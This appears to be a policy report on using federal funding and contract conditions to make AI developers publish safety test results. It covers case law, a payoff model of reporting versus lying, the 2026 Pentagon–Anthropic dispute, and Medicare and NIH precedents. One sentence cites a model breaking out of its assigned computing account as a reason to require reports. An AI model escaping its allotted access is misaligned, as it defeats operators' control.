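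*Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights*, or *FAIR* (2006), concerned a law that cut off federal funding to universities if they did not give military recruiters the same access to campus as other employers. A group of law schools objected because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that Congress could have required access directly, so the condition took away no right the schools had. The schools had to send some messages for the recruiters, such as an email with the time and place of a visit, but these were factual and incidental to giving access. The schools could still criticise the military freely.

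*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned two conditions that Congress had set on money for groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. The groups could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. They challenged the second condition and won. The Court said that a funder may decide what its money pays for, but may not "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself". An organisation cannot hold a policy only while doing government-funded work, so the condition also controlled what the groups said on their own time and with their own money.

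The Court admitted that the line was "hardly clear". In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it had let the government bar family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion, because the clinics could still offer that counseling outside the funded project.

### A contract term that covers every model

In the earlier invented example, an agency pays a developer $4 million a year to use one model. The agency could add a term that requires the developer to publish the safety test results for all its models, including those the agency does not buy. It would have a good safety reason to do so, because the developer's most dangerous model may be one it uses only in-house. Whether the term is lawful depends on how much of it falls inside the funded programme and on what it makes the developer say.

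Test results for the model that the agency uses are clearly inside the programme. The agency can ask for them just as it could ask for crash test results when buying a fleet of cars. The developer's other models are a harder case, because none of the $4 million pays for them. The agency might argue that they share parts with the one it bought. If the developer built two models on the same base, a dangerous ability in one suggests that the other may have it too, and a flaw in an internal model that monitors the agency's system could directly affect the agency. That argument is weak for a separate biology model that the developer sells only to drug companies. The agency could still say that the developer's record with the biology model shows whether it is a responsible supplier, but this would justify showing the results to the agency rather than publishing them.

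Publication is speech, and the term dictates its content. But the term is less demanding than the one Congress imposed on the HIV/AIDS groups, because the developer has to disclose facts about its own products, not agree with a government opinion. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been fairly lenient towards rules that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. A table of test scores would probably qualify, but a required estimate of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe might not, since experts disagree about that. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. Requiring developers to publish tests of whether a model spreads political falsehoods would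 raise similar objections.

*FAIR* gives the agency its best defence. If Congress could pass a law requiring every developer to publish these results, a contract can require it too, even for models the government doesn't buy. So the all-models term depends largely on whether courts would accept a direct duty that broad. California already imposes a narrower one on large developers. If courts would not accept the broader duty, the term would probably fail for models unconnected with the contract.

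The agency can avoid much of this risk by drafting narrower conditions. It could name the tests and deadlines, and require publication only for the model it buys and others built on the same base. For the developer's other models, it could ask for a confidential report of any incident that might affect the agency's system. These conditions would be much easier to defend, but the agency might learn nothing about a dangerous model unrelated to its own.

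### Who may impose a condition

A reasonable condition can still be unlawful if the official who wrote it lacked the authority. The Constitution gives the power to spend to Congress, so an agency can add only the conditions that Congress has allowed. Congress often gives this permission in broad terms, and judges then disagree about what those terms cover. In 2017 the Justice Department told recipients of a police grant to certify that they complied with a law on sharing immigration information. The grant statute required them to comply with "all other applicable Federal laws". Three federal appeals courts read this as covering only laws about grants and rejected the condition, while a fourth read it more broadly and upheld it.

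*The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions*, a 2026 law review article by Huberfeld and Lawrence, argues that courts should treat conditions differently depending on the kind of power behind them. It calls a condition "statutory" if it comes from Congress or from an agency using power Congress gave it to make binding rules. An "executive" condition rests on an official's discretion over whom to investigate, what to approve or whom to favour, or on a threat to do something illegal. A condition can change from one kind to the other. For example, federal health officials long approved states' Medicaid experiments only if they would not increase federal spending, and in 2025 Congress made that policy law.

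A reporting clause that the government adopted through formal rulemaking would be a statutory condition. If officials privately warned a developer that it would win no more contracts unless it joined the voluntary cyber tests, that would be an executive condition. The GSA's AI clause is harder to classify because it went through public comment without becoming a formal rule.

Huberfeld and Lawrence worry about executive conditions because officials can make them in secret and without a majority in Congress, aim them at a single target, and drop them before a judge gets involved. But agencies need some discretion to run their programmes, and if every informal request could end in court, officials might become rigid or more secretive. Huberfeld and Lawrence therefore want judges to look harder at conditions with particular warning signs. In free speech cases, the warning signs are that the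 condition comes from someone who does not normally run the programme, such as the president, or that it ties several programmes together. In disputes over Congress's control of spending, the warning sign is that the condition gives the executive resources Congress never granted. Their example is the free legal work that law firms promised the Trump administration to escape sanctions.

Most of this suits AI reporting. It is ordinary work for a contracting officer to ask a supplier for red-teaming results, but not for a president to demand them from one named developer under threat of losing every federal contract. The test about tying programmes together needs more care. A reporting duty works best when every agency imposes the same one, because the developer can then write a single report and has no reason to prefer the agency that asks for the least information. Courts could accept a common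 clause under which each agency withholds only its own payments, while remaining suspicious of threats to cancel unrelated contracts all at once.

### Recent rulings on grant conditions

The second Trump administration has added many new conditions to federal grants, and recipients have challenged them in court. The most useful ruling for AI reporting is *County of King v. Turner* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Thirty-one cities, counties and local agencies had won housing and transport grants worth billions of dollars. The two departments in charge then told them to accept new terms on discrimination, immigration, abortion and "gender ideology" or lose the money. In August 2026 the court upheld most of a preliminary injunction against these terms. It thought the local governments were likely to win but did not finally decide the case.

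One term required recipients to certify that none of their programmes, federally funded or not, broke federal discrimination law. The departments relied on a civil rights statute that covers only programmes receiving federal money, so the court said they could demand this assurance for funded programmes but not for the rest. The all-models term has the same weakness if the agency relies on a similarly limited statute. The court was interpreting the civil rights statute, though, and did not rule on whether Congress could have gone further.

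The housing department defended other terms by citing its power to set conditions for running a homelessness programme in "an effective and efficient manner". The Ninth Circuit replied that these words cover the operation of the programme, not the president's views on other subjects. An AI condition could pass this test if it served the funded work. For instance, the operator of a public research computer has good reason to ask its users to report a model that breaks out of its assigned account.

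The court also rejected a term in which recipients agreed in advance that their compliance was "material" to payment. Materiality is one of the things the government must prove when it sues over a false certification, and the court said judges must decide it from the facts of each case, so an agency cannot settle it by contract. This could affect AI purchasing, because OMB told agencies in its memo on biased AI to identify the memo's requirements as material in their contracts. The ruling concerned grants, and agencies have more authority over purchases, but the court based part of its reasoning on the False Claims Act, which covers both. One of the three judges, Patrick Bumatay, dissented on this point and would have upheld most of the new terms.

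Free speech rulings have gone both ways. In 2025 a judge in Rhode Island blocked conditions on housing and health grants that barred recipients from promoting diversity programmes or "gender ideology", partly because officials had imposed them on a whole class of existing programmes at once. The same year, a judge in Massachusetts ruled for Harvard University after the administration terminated $2.2 billion of its grants, and the government appealed. But in 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a broad First Amendment challenge to a certification about diversity programmes. Judges also disagree on whether the limits in *Dole* apply when the president, rather than Congress, sets the condition. The Supreme Court may settle some of this. According to Mealey's *Researchers Granted More Time To Oppose Government's Petition In Grant Case* (2026), the government has asked it to decide whether officials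 may consider a research project's viewpoint when they award money.

A recipient can be legally right and still go without its money for a long time. In two interim orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that claims for payment under a terminated grant probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court for money claims against the government. Huberfeld and Lawrence point out that this court cannot grant preliminary relief. Ordinary federal courts can still hear challenges to the policy behind a termination, though they disagree about how far that power extends. A university laboratory that loses its grant over a disputed safety report might have to close before it gets a judgment, so even a legally doubtful condition can put heavy pressure on a small recipient. Cedarbaum (2026), in *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight*, warns that these lawsuits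 may increase judges' power as much as Congress's, and argues that Congress must defend its control of spending.

### What the president can already require

The president has more freedom to set conditions on federal contracts than on grants. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to oversee frontier developers without a new act of Congress. They judged federal funding conditions "reasonably likely" to play some part. The Procurement Act lets the president set policies for government purchasing, and courts have generally required only a "reasonably close nexus" between such a policy and the act's aim of economical and efficient purchasing. Bullock and colleagues concluded that an order putting safety conditions in all federal AI contracts would probably survive a legal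 challenge. They were less sure about an order covering grants, because the power to set grant conditions ultimately comes from Congress.

Federal purchasing rules already offer a model for such a clause. They require suppliers of refrigerators and air conditioners to track and report chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a similar rule could make AI suppliers report their tests. The memo also discusses much stronger terms, such as a ban on releasing any sufficiently advanced model before someone has reviewed it and found it safe. This would work as a licence, but only for companies that receive federal money. The government could partly close this gap by forbidding its contractors to do business with developers that ignore the conditions. Bullock and colleagues call this "novel and aggressive" but expect it to hold up in court.

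That last forecast looks optimistic. Appeals courts had already blocked President Biden's order requiring federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Four months after the memo, another appeals court held in *Nebraska v. Su* that the Procurement Act did not let him set a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. A safety report on a model that an agency uses is far more relevant to good purchasing than either of those rules, so the memo's main conclusion still seems right. The legal case for requiring reports is weaker for models the government does not buy, and weaker still for companies that do not sell to it.

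### The European rule

European Union law deals with the all-models problem more directly. The 2014 directive on public procurement requires a public buyer's criteria for choosing between bids, and its conditions for carrying out the contract, to be linked to the contract's subject matter. They can cover how the supplier makes the product, so a city buying a chatbot could give points for safety tests done while the developer was training the chatbot's model. But the directive's preamble says that buyers should not require bidders to have a general policy of social or environmental responsibility, and requiring a company-wide AI safety plan could face the same objection.

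The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this rule in *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003). An Austrian authority buying electricity had given bidders extra points based on how much renewable power they could supply beyond what the authority itself would use. The court held this unlawful because the points depended on electricity for other customers. A European buyer that scored developers on tests of models it was not buying would probably lose for the same reason, whether or not the tests were speech.

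## When is losing the money a strong enough threat?

A lawful condition changes what a recipient does only if the recipient expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. The expected loss from a breach depends on how much the recipient could lose and how likely the funder is to notice and act. Federal contracts probably give frontier developers enough reason to hand over routine safety reports, but not to reveal something that would seriously hurt their business.

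### A model of the recipient's choice

Assume that a recipient cares only about money, and that six numbers describe its position:

- B is what it gains from the funding, after paying for the funded work.
- c is the cost of preparing the report.
- h is the harm the report does to the recipient by what it reveals, such as lost customers or a delayed product.
- d is the probability that the funder detects a breach.
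- w is the probability that the funder withholds the money once it has detected the breach.
- L is what the recipient loses if the funder withholds.

A recipient that refuses the money gains nothing. If it takes the money and reports, it gains B − c − h. If it takes the money and defaults by filing no report, it gains B − d × w × L on average, because it loses L only when the funder both detects the breach and acts.

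Reporting is therefore at least as good for the recipient as defaulting when c + h ≤ d × w × L, and at least as good as refusing the money when c + h ≤ B. A larger grant makes the second condition easier to meet, but it discourages defaulting only if the recipient expects to lose the money for it.

A funder can often take back no more than it gave, in which case L is no larger than B. Since d and w are probabilities, the expected loss, d × w × L, cannot exceed L or B. A company that has no intention of reporting can then expect to do at least as well by taking the money and defaulting as by refusing it. To deter such a company, the expected loss has to exceed B, which requires some penalty beyond losing the funding. Liability for fraud, a ban on future contracts or a damaged reputation with other customers could provide one.

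### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, with amounts in millions of dollars. Funding is worth B = 200 to a developer, who would lose all of it if the funder withheld it, so L = 200. A report costs c = 5 to prepare and does h = 20 of harm. A missing report is easy to notice, so d = 0.9.

If the funder punishes only 2% of the breaches it detects (w = 0.02), the developer's expected loss from defaulting is 0.9 × 0.02 × 200 = 3.6. Reporting would cost it 25, so it does better by defaulting. A w this low is plausible, since some funders have never imposed their penalties. Reporting becomes the better choice once w passes 25 ÷ (0.9 × 200), or about 0.14, so punishing one in seven detected breaches would be enough.

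But the developer can also file a false report. It still pays c, because a convincing false report takes work, but it avoids h. The funder can catch the lie only by examining the report's contents, so suppose that d falls to 0.1. Even if the funder punishes 95% of the lies it catches, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.95 × 200 = 19. Lying saves the developer 20, which is more than it expects to lose.

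| Chance that a detected breach is punished (w) | Average gain from an honest report | From no report | From a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 175 | 196.4 | 194.6 |
| 0.14 | 175 | 174.8 | 192.2 |
| 0.50 | 175 | 110 | 185 |
| 0.95 | 175 | 29 | 176 |

Silence is the developer's best choice when w is 0.02, but lying becomes better at about 0.03. Honest reporting is never better than both, and even certain punishment only makes it as good as lying. A funder that cracked down on missing reports would receive many more reports and might think the condition was working, although this developer had only switched from not reporting to reporting falsely.

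The funder has to catch more lies or penalize each one more heavily. If outside audits raised d for false reports from 0.1 to 0.3, honest reporting would be the better choice whenever w was above a third. Tripling L for a false report would have the same effect. The False Claims Act can do roughly this by letting the government claim three times its damages, but the government must prove that the false statement was made knowingly and mattered to payment.

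The model leaves out many influences on reporting. Many companies report because the law requires it or because their staff would object to lying, and an employee who knows the truth may tell someone. But a manager who expects to leave before any penalty arrives may care less about L than the company should.

### Why the funder may not follow through

The example treats w as fixed, but the government decides whether to withhold the money after it has discovered the breach. By then the threat has already failed, and carrying it out harms the government too. Let S be the government's loss if the service ends, including the burden of finding a replacement. Let G be the value of deterrence, meaning the better reporting the government can expect later from this recipient and from others that are watching. A government that weighs only these two things withholds when G is larger than S.

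Suppose an agency would spend $50 million replacing a model that its staff use every day, and punishing the developer would make that developer's later reports worth $10 million more. If nobody else is watching, the agency will not withhold the money. The developer can make the same calculation, so it treats w as zero, whatever the contract's terms. If twenty other suppliers are watching, and the punishment would make each one's reports worth $3 million more, G rises to $70 million and the threat becomes credible. A government therefore has more reason to punish when it publishes its decisions and uses the same condition in many contracts.

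The funder may also deter more with a smaller penalty. In the worked example, if the funder threatens to withhold the full $200 million but does so only 2% of the time, a developer that fails to report loses $3.6 million on average. If the funder withheld only $40 million, it might keep the service and be willing to act 80% of the time. The expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 40 = $28.8 million, enough to make reporting worthwhile. Medicare similarly makes a small cut to the payments of hospitals that do not report quality data. A payment gate also makes the penalty more likely to be applied, because nobody has to decide to punish, although an official who needs the service may still find a way to waive it.

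A government can also reduce S by buying from several suppliers. If its staff can switch to another model within a week, the developer has much less reason to think its funding is safe.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The US government carried out a threat of this kind in 2026, in a dispute about how the military could use AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would stop it working with any federal agency and designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on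 or sabotage the military. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

The two threats undercut each other, since a government that might compel a company to keep supplying it presumably thinks it would miss the product. Anthropic refused despite both threats, and President Trump told every agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

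The Pentagon still needed the service. According to the court's order, it kept pursuing a contract immediately afterwards, writing "we are very close here". It also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to Anthropic's motion as summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic offered to supply its models at nominal cost throughout the transition, which made it cheaper for the government to punish the company. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and had said it would no longer depend on a single provider. Its next threat to a supplier will be more credible, because S is now lower and suppliers have seen it act.

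The district court found that the government had acted from a desire "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its criticism. A funder gets G by making an example of a developer, but the court held that doing so here was unlawful retaliation for speech. It also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers. An agency that dropped a developer for failing to file reports, under a term it had published beforehand, would be in a much stronger legal position. The law on the supply chain designation remains unsettled. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation under a different statute, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

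The episode is a discouraging test of the government's leverage. Anthropic could not hide its refusal and had good reason to expect punishment, but it still gave up the contracts. It told the court that dropping the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values". A quarterly safety report is a much smaller demand, so the refusal does not show that Anthropic would give up contracts to avoid reporting.

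### What federal contracts are worth to a developer

In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the district court's order in the company's lawsuit. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is about $183 million a day, so the full value of the agreement was little more than one day's revenue.

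The company's total public-sector business was larger. Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation* summarises statements three executives gave in court in March. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public-sector business, had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts) from public customers in 2026. He expected to lose more than $150 million of it immediately. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone was at risk. He thought the loss could reach "multiple billions" if other customers also cut ties.

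Even $500 million is only about 0.7% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The investment research site Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Revenue also overstates B, because B is the gain after costs. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, according to Mowshowitz. The table applies that margin to three amounts of revenue. Reporting costs, c + h, are still $25 million as in the worked example, but now per year. The last column shows how often the government would have to punish a missing report if d is still 0.9 and L equals B. The $3 billion in the bottom row is an assumed value for Rao's "multiple billions".

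| What the developer stands to lose | Revenue a year | Share of annual revenue | Profit at 11% | w needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | $100 million | 0.15% | $11 million | Impossible |
| All public-sector sales | $500 million | 0.7% | $55 million | 0.51 |
| Sales to contractors and other wary customers too | $3 billion | 4.5% | $330 million | 0.08 |

In the top row, reporting costs more than the agreement earns, so the developer would do better to refuse the agreement than to report. These profit estimates are probably too low. Once a company has trained a model, selling it to one more agency costs relatively little, so the margin on government sales may be well above the company's average. Anthropic also expected its public-sector business to grow to billions of dollars over five years, and it would count some of that future business in B.

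The $25 million figure for c + h may be too high, because sending a federal agency the documents that California already makes large developers publish would cost little and reveal nothing new. If c + h were $2 million, the government could deter companies from withholding reports by punishing one missing report in five if the penalty were losing the Pentagon agreement alone, or one in 25 if it were losing all public-sector sales. California's $1 million fine is a weaker threat, because it would not outweigh a $2 million cost of reporting even if the state imposed it every time.

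Reporting a serious incident could harm a developer far more. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled them for every customer to comply, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard. A developer might reasonably fear that an alarming report would lead to something similar. If it had to stop all sales for a week, it could lose nearly $1.3 billion in revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, more than twice what Anthropic had expected from the whole public sector in 2026. No plausible w would make direct government contracts worth that much, so the threat of losing them is least likely to secure the reports that a government most needs.

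### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, became public on 26 October. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the prospectus warns that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to ask for extra protection in their contracts. An earlier version that Reuters saw mentioned possible "material revenue losses" and said that selling to agencies carries added risks, including a change in the government's view of the company.

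These warnings suggest that Anthropic fears the reaction of private customers as well as the loss of government sales. Its executives had given examples in March. One business partner replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers asked what the dispute meant for them. In the model, such losses raise L above B, which makes the threat stronger than if Anthropic lost only the government contract.

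This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the executives were asking a court to stop the government and so had reason to describe the damage as severe, and because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters at 45%, although nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the dispute. A routine penalty would frighten customers much less. The government had called Anthropic a danger to national security, while an agency that holds back one instalment over a late report accuses the company only of missing a deadline.

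In its prospectus, Anthropic also acknowledges that its views on AI safety could bring it worse treatment in government contracts, but it expects to continue its political advocacy, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### How much flow-down adds

The Pentagon has used a special version of Claude since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and defence contractors build Claude into their own products. A flow-down term can extend the reporting condition through these partners and contractors, but its strength depends on how much of the other company's business it covers.

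A narrow term would let cloud providers and contractors use a model in government work only if its developer reports. A developer that refused would lose its indirect government sales as well as its direct ones. Some of the indirect revenue may already be counted in Anthropic's $500 million public-sector figure, so the term probably wouldn't add billions to what a developer stands to lose. It would mostly stop developers from avoiding the condition by selling through a reseller.

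A broad term would bar government suppliers from doing any business with a developer that does not report. Rao estimated that Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. The effect would be greater if the term covered cloud companies, which sell developers' models and rent developers the chips to train and run those models. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A developer cut off from its computing suppliers might not survive, so L would exceed the harm from almost any report.

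But the government would have trouble making that threat credible. An agency would have to stop buying from any large cloud company that kept serving the developer, and many agencies depend on those companies for everyday computing, so S would be enormous. The broad term is also legally doubtful. Bullock and colleagues expected a ban on dealing with noncompliant developers to survive in court, but the district court in the Anthropic case held that Hegseth's ban on unrelated business went beyond the statute he relied on. The ruling does not settle the matter, because that statute concerns military supply chains and not general purchasing. But it does make it look hard for a reporting condition to lawfully put at risk the billions in the bottom row of the table.

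A developer whose parent company relies on government work may have more to lose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions that SpaceX owns xAI. SpaceX launches satellites and astronauts for the government, so it could lose far more federal revenue than Anthropic, which Axios says owes its lead largely to business customers. But the government needs those launches, and courts may distrust a threat to cancel them over a missing AI report because the programmes are unrelated.

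### Developers that can walk away

A developer that sells nothing to the state, and doesn't want to, has no public money to lose, so B is zero. If reporting is at all burdensome, the developer does better by refusing the government's terms, and neither better detection nor a larger penalty changes that. Flow-down requirements reach such a company only if it sells to firms that do government work or depends on them for computing.

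Companies that do sell to the government can also give up their contracts. Even if the government made both silence and lying unprofitable, a developer would stay only while the cost of honest reporting (c + h) was no more than its gain from federal contracts (B). Suppose three developers each gain $50 million from these contracts, and honest reporting would cost them $5 million, $25 million and $300 million. The first two would report. The third, which has the most damaging information, would give up its contracts. Its departure might make officials suspicious, but they would lose the contractual right to ask it anything.

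A developer can also partly withdraw by selling the government an older model and keeping its newest one for other customers or its own research. If the condition covers only the models that agencies buy, the developer keeps most of B without reporting anything about its newest model.

University groups and young companies that depend on public computing have fewer alternatives, so even a small chance of losing access could make them report.

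## Have reporting conditions produced reports?

Funding conditions have produced reports in hospitals and medical research, though the evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. The clearest success is an American law under which hospitals faced a small cut in their payments if they did not submit data, and nearly all of them submitted it. Two large research funders got more papers into public archives after they began withholding money. Clinical trial results are also reported more often than before, but most still arrive late, and it is hard to tell how much the funding condition contributed to the improvement.

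### A small cut for hospitals

American Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65, raises its payments to hospitals each year. A 2003 law took 0.4 percentage points off this increase for any hospital that did not submit data on ten measures of care, so a 3.3% rise would become 2.9%. The measures covered care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, such as how often heart attack patients got aspirin on arrival. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, published each hospital's results online.

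In the first round, 3,839 of the 3,906 hospitals that faced the cut (98.3%) met the requirements, according to CMS's *Nearly All Eligible Hospitals Are Reporting Quality of Care Data* (2004). This total includes 150 hospitals that certified they had no eligible patients, according to *Hospital Quality Data* (2006) from GAO, Congress's audit office. Excluding them from both numbers hardly changes the rate.

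Hospitals had been much slower to report when they had no money at stake. A voluntary scheme using the same ten measures began in December 2002, with the backing of the main hospital associations. When CMS first published the data in October 2003, fewer than 470 hospitals had shared data on even one measure. The number had reached 1,407 by the following February, according to CMS (2004), but Congress had passed the new law by then. In May 2004, six weeks before the deadline, CMS counted 1,034 hospitals that met the law's standard, about a quarter of those that faced the cut. By mid-August, nearly all the hospitals that faced the cut met the standard.

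Such a jump in three months is hard to explain except by the deadline, so it shows that the law made hospitals report sooner. It is weaker evidence of how many would never have reported without the law. By May, 3,449 hospitals had registered with the voluntary scheme, so many were probably already preparing to report, and some would have done so eventually without the threat.

Hospitals exempt from the cut give some idea of how many would report without it. Medicare pays "critical access hospitals", which are small and mostly remote, based on their costs, so they lost no funding by not reporting. *CAH Participation in Hospital Compare and Initial Results* (Casey and Moscovice, 2006) found that 41% of them had submitted data on at least one measure by September 2005. Participation ranged from zero in four states to 86% in another.

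| Hospitals | Money at stake | Share reporting | What counted as reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to the cut, May 2004 | Cut approaching | 26% | The law's full standard |
| Subject to the cut, August 2004 | 0.4 points | 98% | The law's full standard |
| Exempt, September 2005 | None | 41% | At least one measure |
| Exempt, September 2006 | None | 53% | At least one measure |
| Exempt, 2007 | None | 69% | At least one measure |

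The exempt hospitals are an imperfect comparison. They have at most 25 beds, they had less practice collecting the data, and many send their heart attack patients to larger hospitals, which leaves them with less to report. These differences probably make the penalty look more effective than it was. But an exempt hospital counted as reporting if it sent a single measure, while hospitals facing the penalty had to send all ten, which would make the penalty look less effective.

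The last two rows come from the Flex Monitoring Team's *CAH Year 2 Hospital Compare Participation and Quality Measure Results* and *CAH Year 4 Hospital Compare Participation and Quality Measure Results*. They show participation rising by 28 percentage points in about two years without any penalty. Some of what the law achieved in one summer might therefore have happened without it, but several years later. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* suggests the same, since 77% of the hospitals it excluded for having no 2004 data were critical access hospitals.

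The exempt hospitals have still not caught up. In *Health Information Network Participation Profiles and Patient-Reported Discharge Information*, Elechi, Akubuiro and colleagues (2026) found that one patient survey score was published for 99.0% of ordinary acute care hospitals but only 71.4% of critical access hospitals. Hospital size explains part of this gap, because CMS publishes the score only if at least 25 patients have completed the survey.

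By April 2005 CMS was publishing 17 hospital measures but had tied only the original ten to payment. California Healthline's *Federal Government Web Site Provides Information on 17 Quality Measures* reports that about 65% of hospitals released all 17. Far more had sent the original ten, which suggests that many hospitals reported only what they had to. But the extra measures were newer, and one concerned a procedure that small hospitals rarely perform, so some hospitals may have had no data to send.

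### Why so little money was enough

The cut amounted to roughly $140,000 a year for an average hospital. That estimate assumes Medicare's annual inpatient spending, which GAO put at $136 billion, was spread evenly across the 3,906 hospitals. It is probably a little high, because some of the money went to hospitals outside this group.

For most hospitals, reporting cost less than that because they already had the data. The Joint Commission, a private body that inspects and accredits hospitals, had accredited about 82% of those in Medicare and had been collecting the same measures from them since 2002, although it let each hospital choose which conditions to cover. CMS let hospitals submit the data they were already collecting for the Commission. About 80% of hospitals used an outside company to send it, usually the one that already handled their accreditation data. CMS also paid contractors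 across the country to help hospitals that had trouble.

The penalty was also nearly certain. Congress had fixed its amount and trigger in the statute, so no official had to decide whether a particular hospital deserved it. CMS could still be flexible about the details, and its *Reporting Hospital Quality Data for Annual Payment Update* (2004) describes a grace period for hospitals that had sent some data by 1 July but not finished. A hospital that lost the full increase one year could still qualify for it the next.

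Medicare lost nothing by penalizing hospitals that didn't report, because it paid slightly less for the same treatment and patients could keep using the same hospital. But when the Pentagon punished Anthropic, it had to replace a model its staff were using. A government that buys AI could follow Medicare's approach by deducting a small fixed percentage from each invoice while a report is missing, and keep using the model.

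Ease of reporting may have mattered as much as the automatic penalty. Few hospitals volunteer reports that require new work. Since July 2024 CMS has required hospitals to ask hip and knee replacement patients about their pain and movement before the operation and again about a year later. A hospital must collect complete answers for at least half of its eligible patients. Berlin, Chopra and colleagues (2025) found in *Low participation in voluntary period for patient-reported outcome performance measures* that only 101 of 2,920 hospitals, or 3.5%, submitted data in a 2023 trial period with no penalty. Some may have been waiting for the compulsory phase. A hospital with $100 million a year in Medicare inpatient claims now risks losing about $1 million if it doesn't meet the requirement, far more than in 2004.

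A larger penalty does not help a recipient that is unable to comply. Congress raised the original cut from 0.4 to 2 percentage points and told CMS to collect more measures. In fiscal year 2007, 93% of the 3,506 eligible hospitals met the requirements, 6% (about 210) failed to meet them and 1% (about 35) chose not to take part, according to CMS's *Majority of Nations Acute Care Hospitals Meet Quality Reporting Goals* (2007). Compliance was five points lower than in the first round despite the larger penalty, but CMS had also made the task harder, partly by starting to check whether the data were accurate. The hospitals that failed may have needed help more than a larger penalty. Since 2015 the penalty has been a quarter of the annual increase, according to CMS's *Hospital Quality Initiative* (2013).

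### Research papers and delayed grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, pays for long projects one year at a time. Since 2008 the law has required its grantees to put their papers in a public archive, where anyone can read them free within a year of publication. At first the NIH did little to enforce this. In May 2012 Poynder (2012) noted that growth in compliance seemed to be levelling off and that the agency kept no statistics on enforcement.

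That November the NIH announced a payment gate. NIH's *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* (2012) sets out the steps:

1. The grantee files an annual progress report that lists the papers the grant has produced.
2. If a paper isn't properly in the archive, the system automatically emails the grantee and sets a date for a reply, two weeks before the next year's funding starts.
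3. The NIH holds the next year's award until the grantee shows that the paper complies or gives a good reason why it cannot, such as the death of its only author.

The gate applied to awards starting from July 2013. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, had introduced its own penalty a year earlier. It would withhold the last payment of a grant, typically 10% of the total, if the resulting papers were not free to read. It would also ignore those papers when judging a researcher's later applications, as Bio-IT World's *Wellcome Trust Gets Tough With Grantees Who Spurn Open Access* (2012) reports. A researcher who expected to apply again therefore risked more than that payment.

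The usual figures for what happened next come from Richard Van Noorden's *Funders punish open-access dodgers*, a Nature news report from April 2014. Physics Today's summary, *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014), says compliance rose from 75% to 82% at the NIH and from 55% in March 2012 to 69% at Wellcome. According to posts about the report collected by Altmetric, the 82% is the share of papers that were publicly accessible a year after publication. These increases closed 28% of the NIH's gap to full compliance and 31% of Wellcome's.

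Wellcome withheld payments 63 times in a year. The NIH had delayed some awards but did not know how many, and neither funder would name the researchers it had penalised, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Do Nature's Publishers Even Read Their Own Articles About Open Access?* (2014). Other researchers could learn that the funders were serious about enforcement, but not who had lost money or for how long.

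Neither funder had a comparison group, and science in general was moving towards free access. The NIH had also made it easier to comply. New software let lead researchers track every paper from their grants, including papers written by others, and in January 2013 universities got a tool for monitoring their staff's compliance. The seven-point rise therefore reflects better tools as well as the threat of delay. Still, the legal duty was already four years old and compliance had been levelling off, so it probably would not have risen this much if the NIH had changed nothing.

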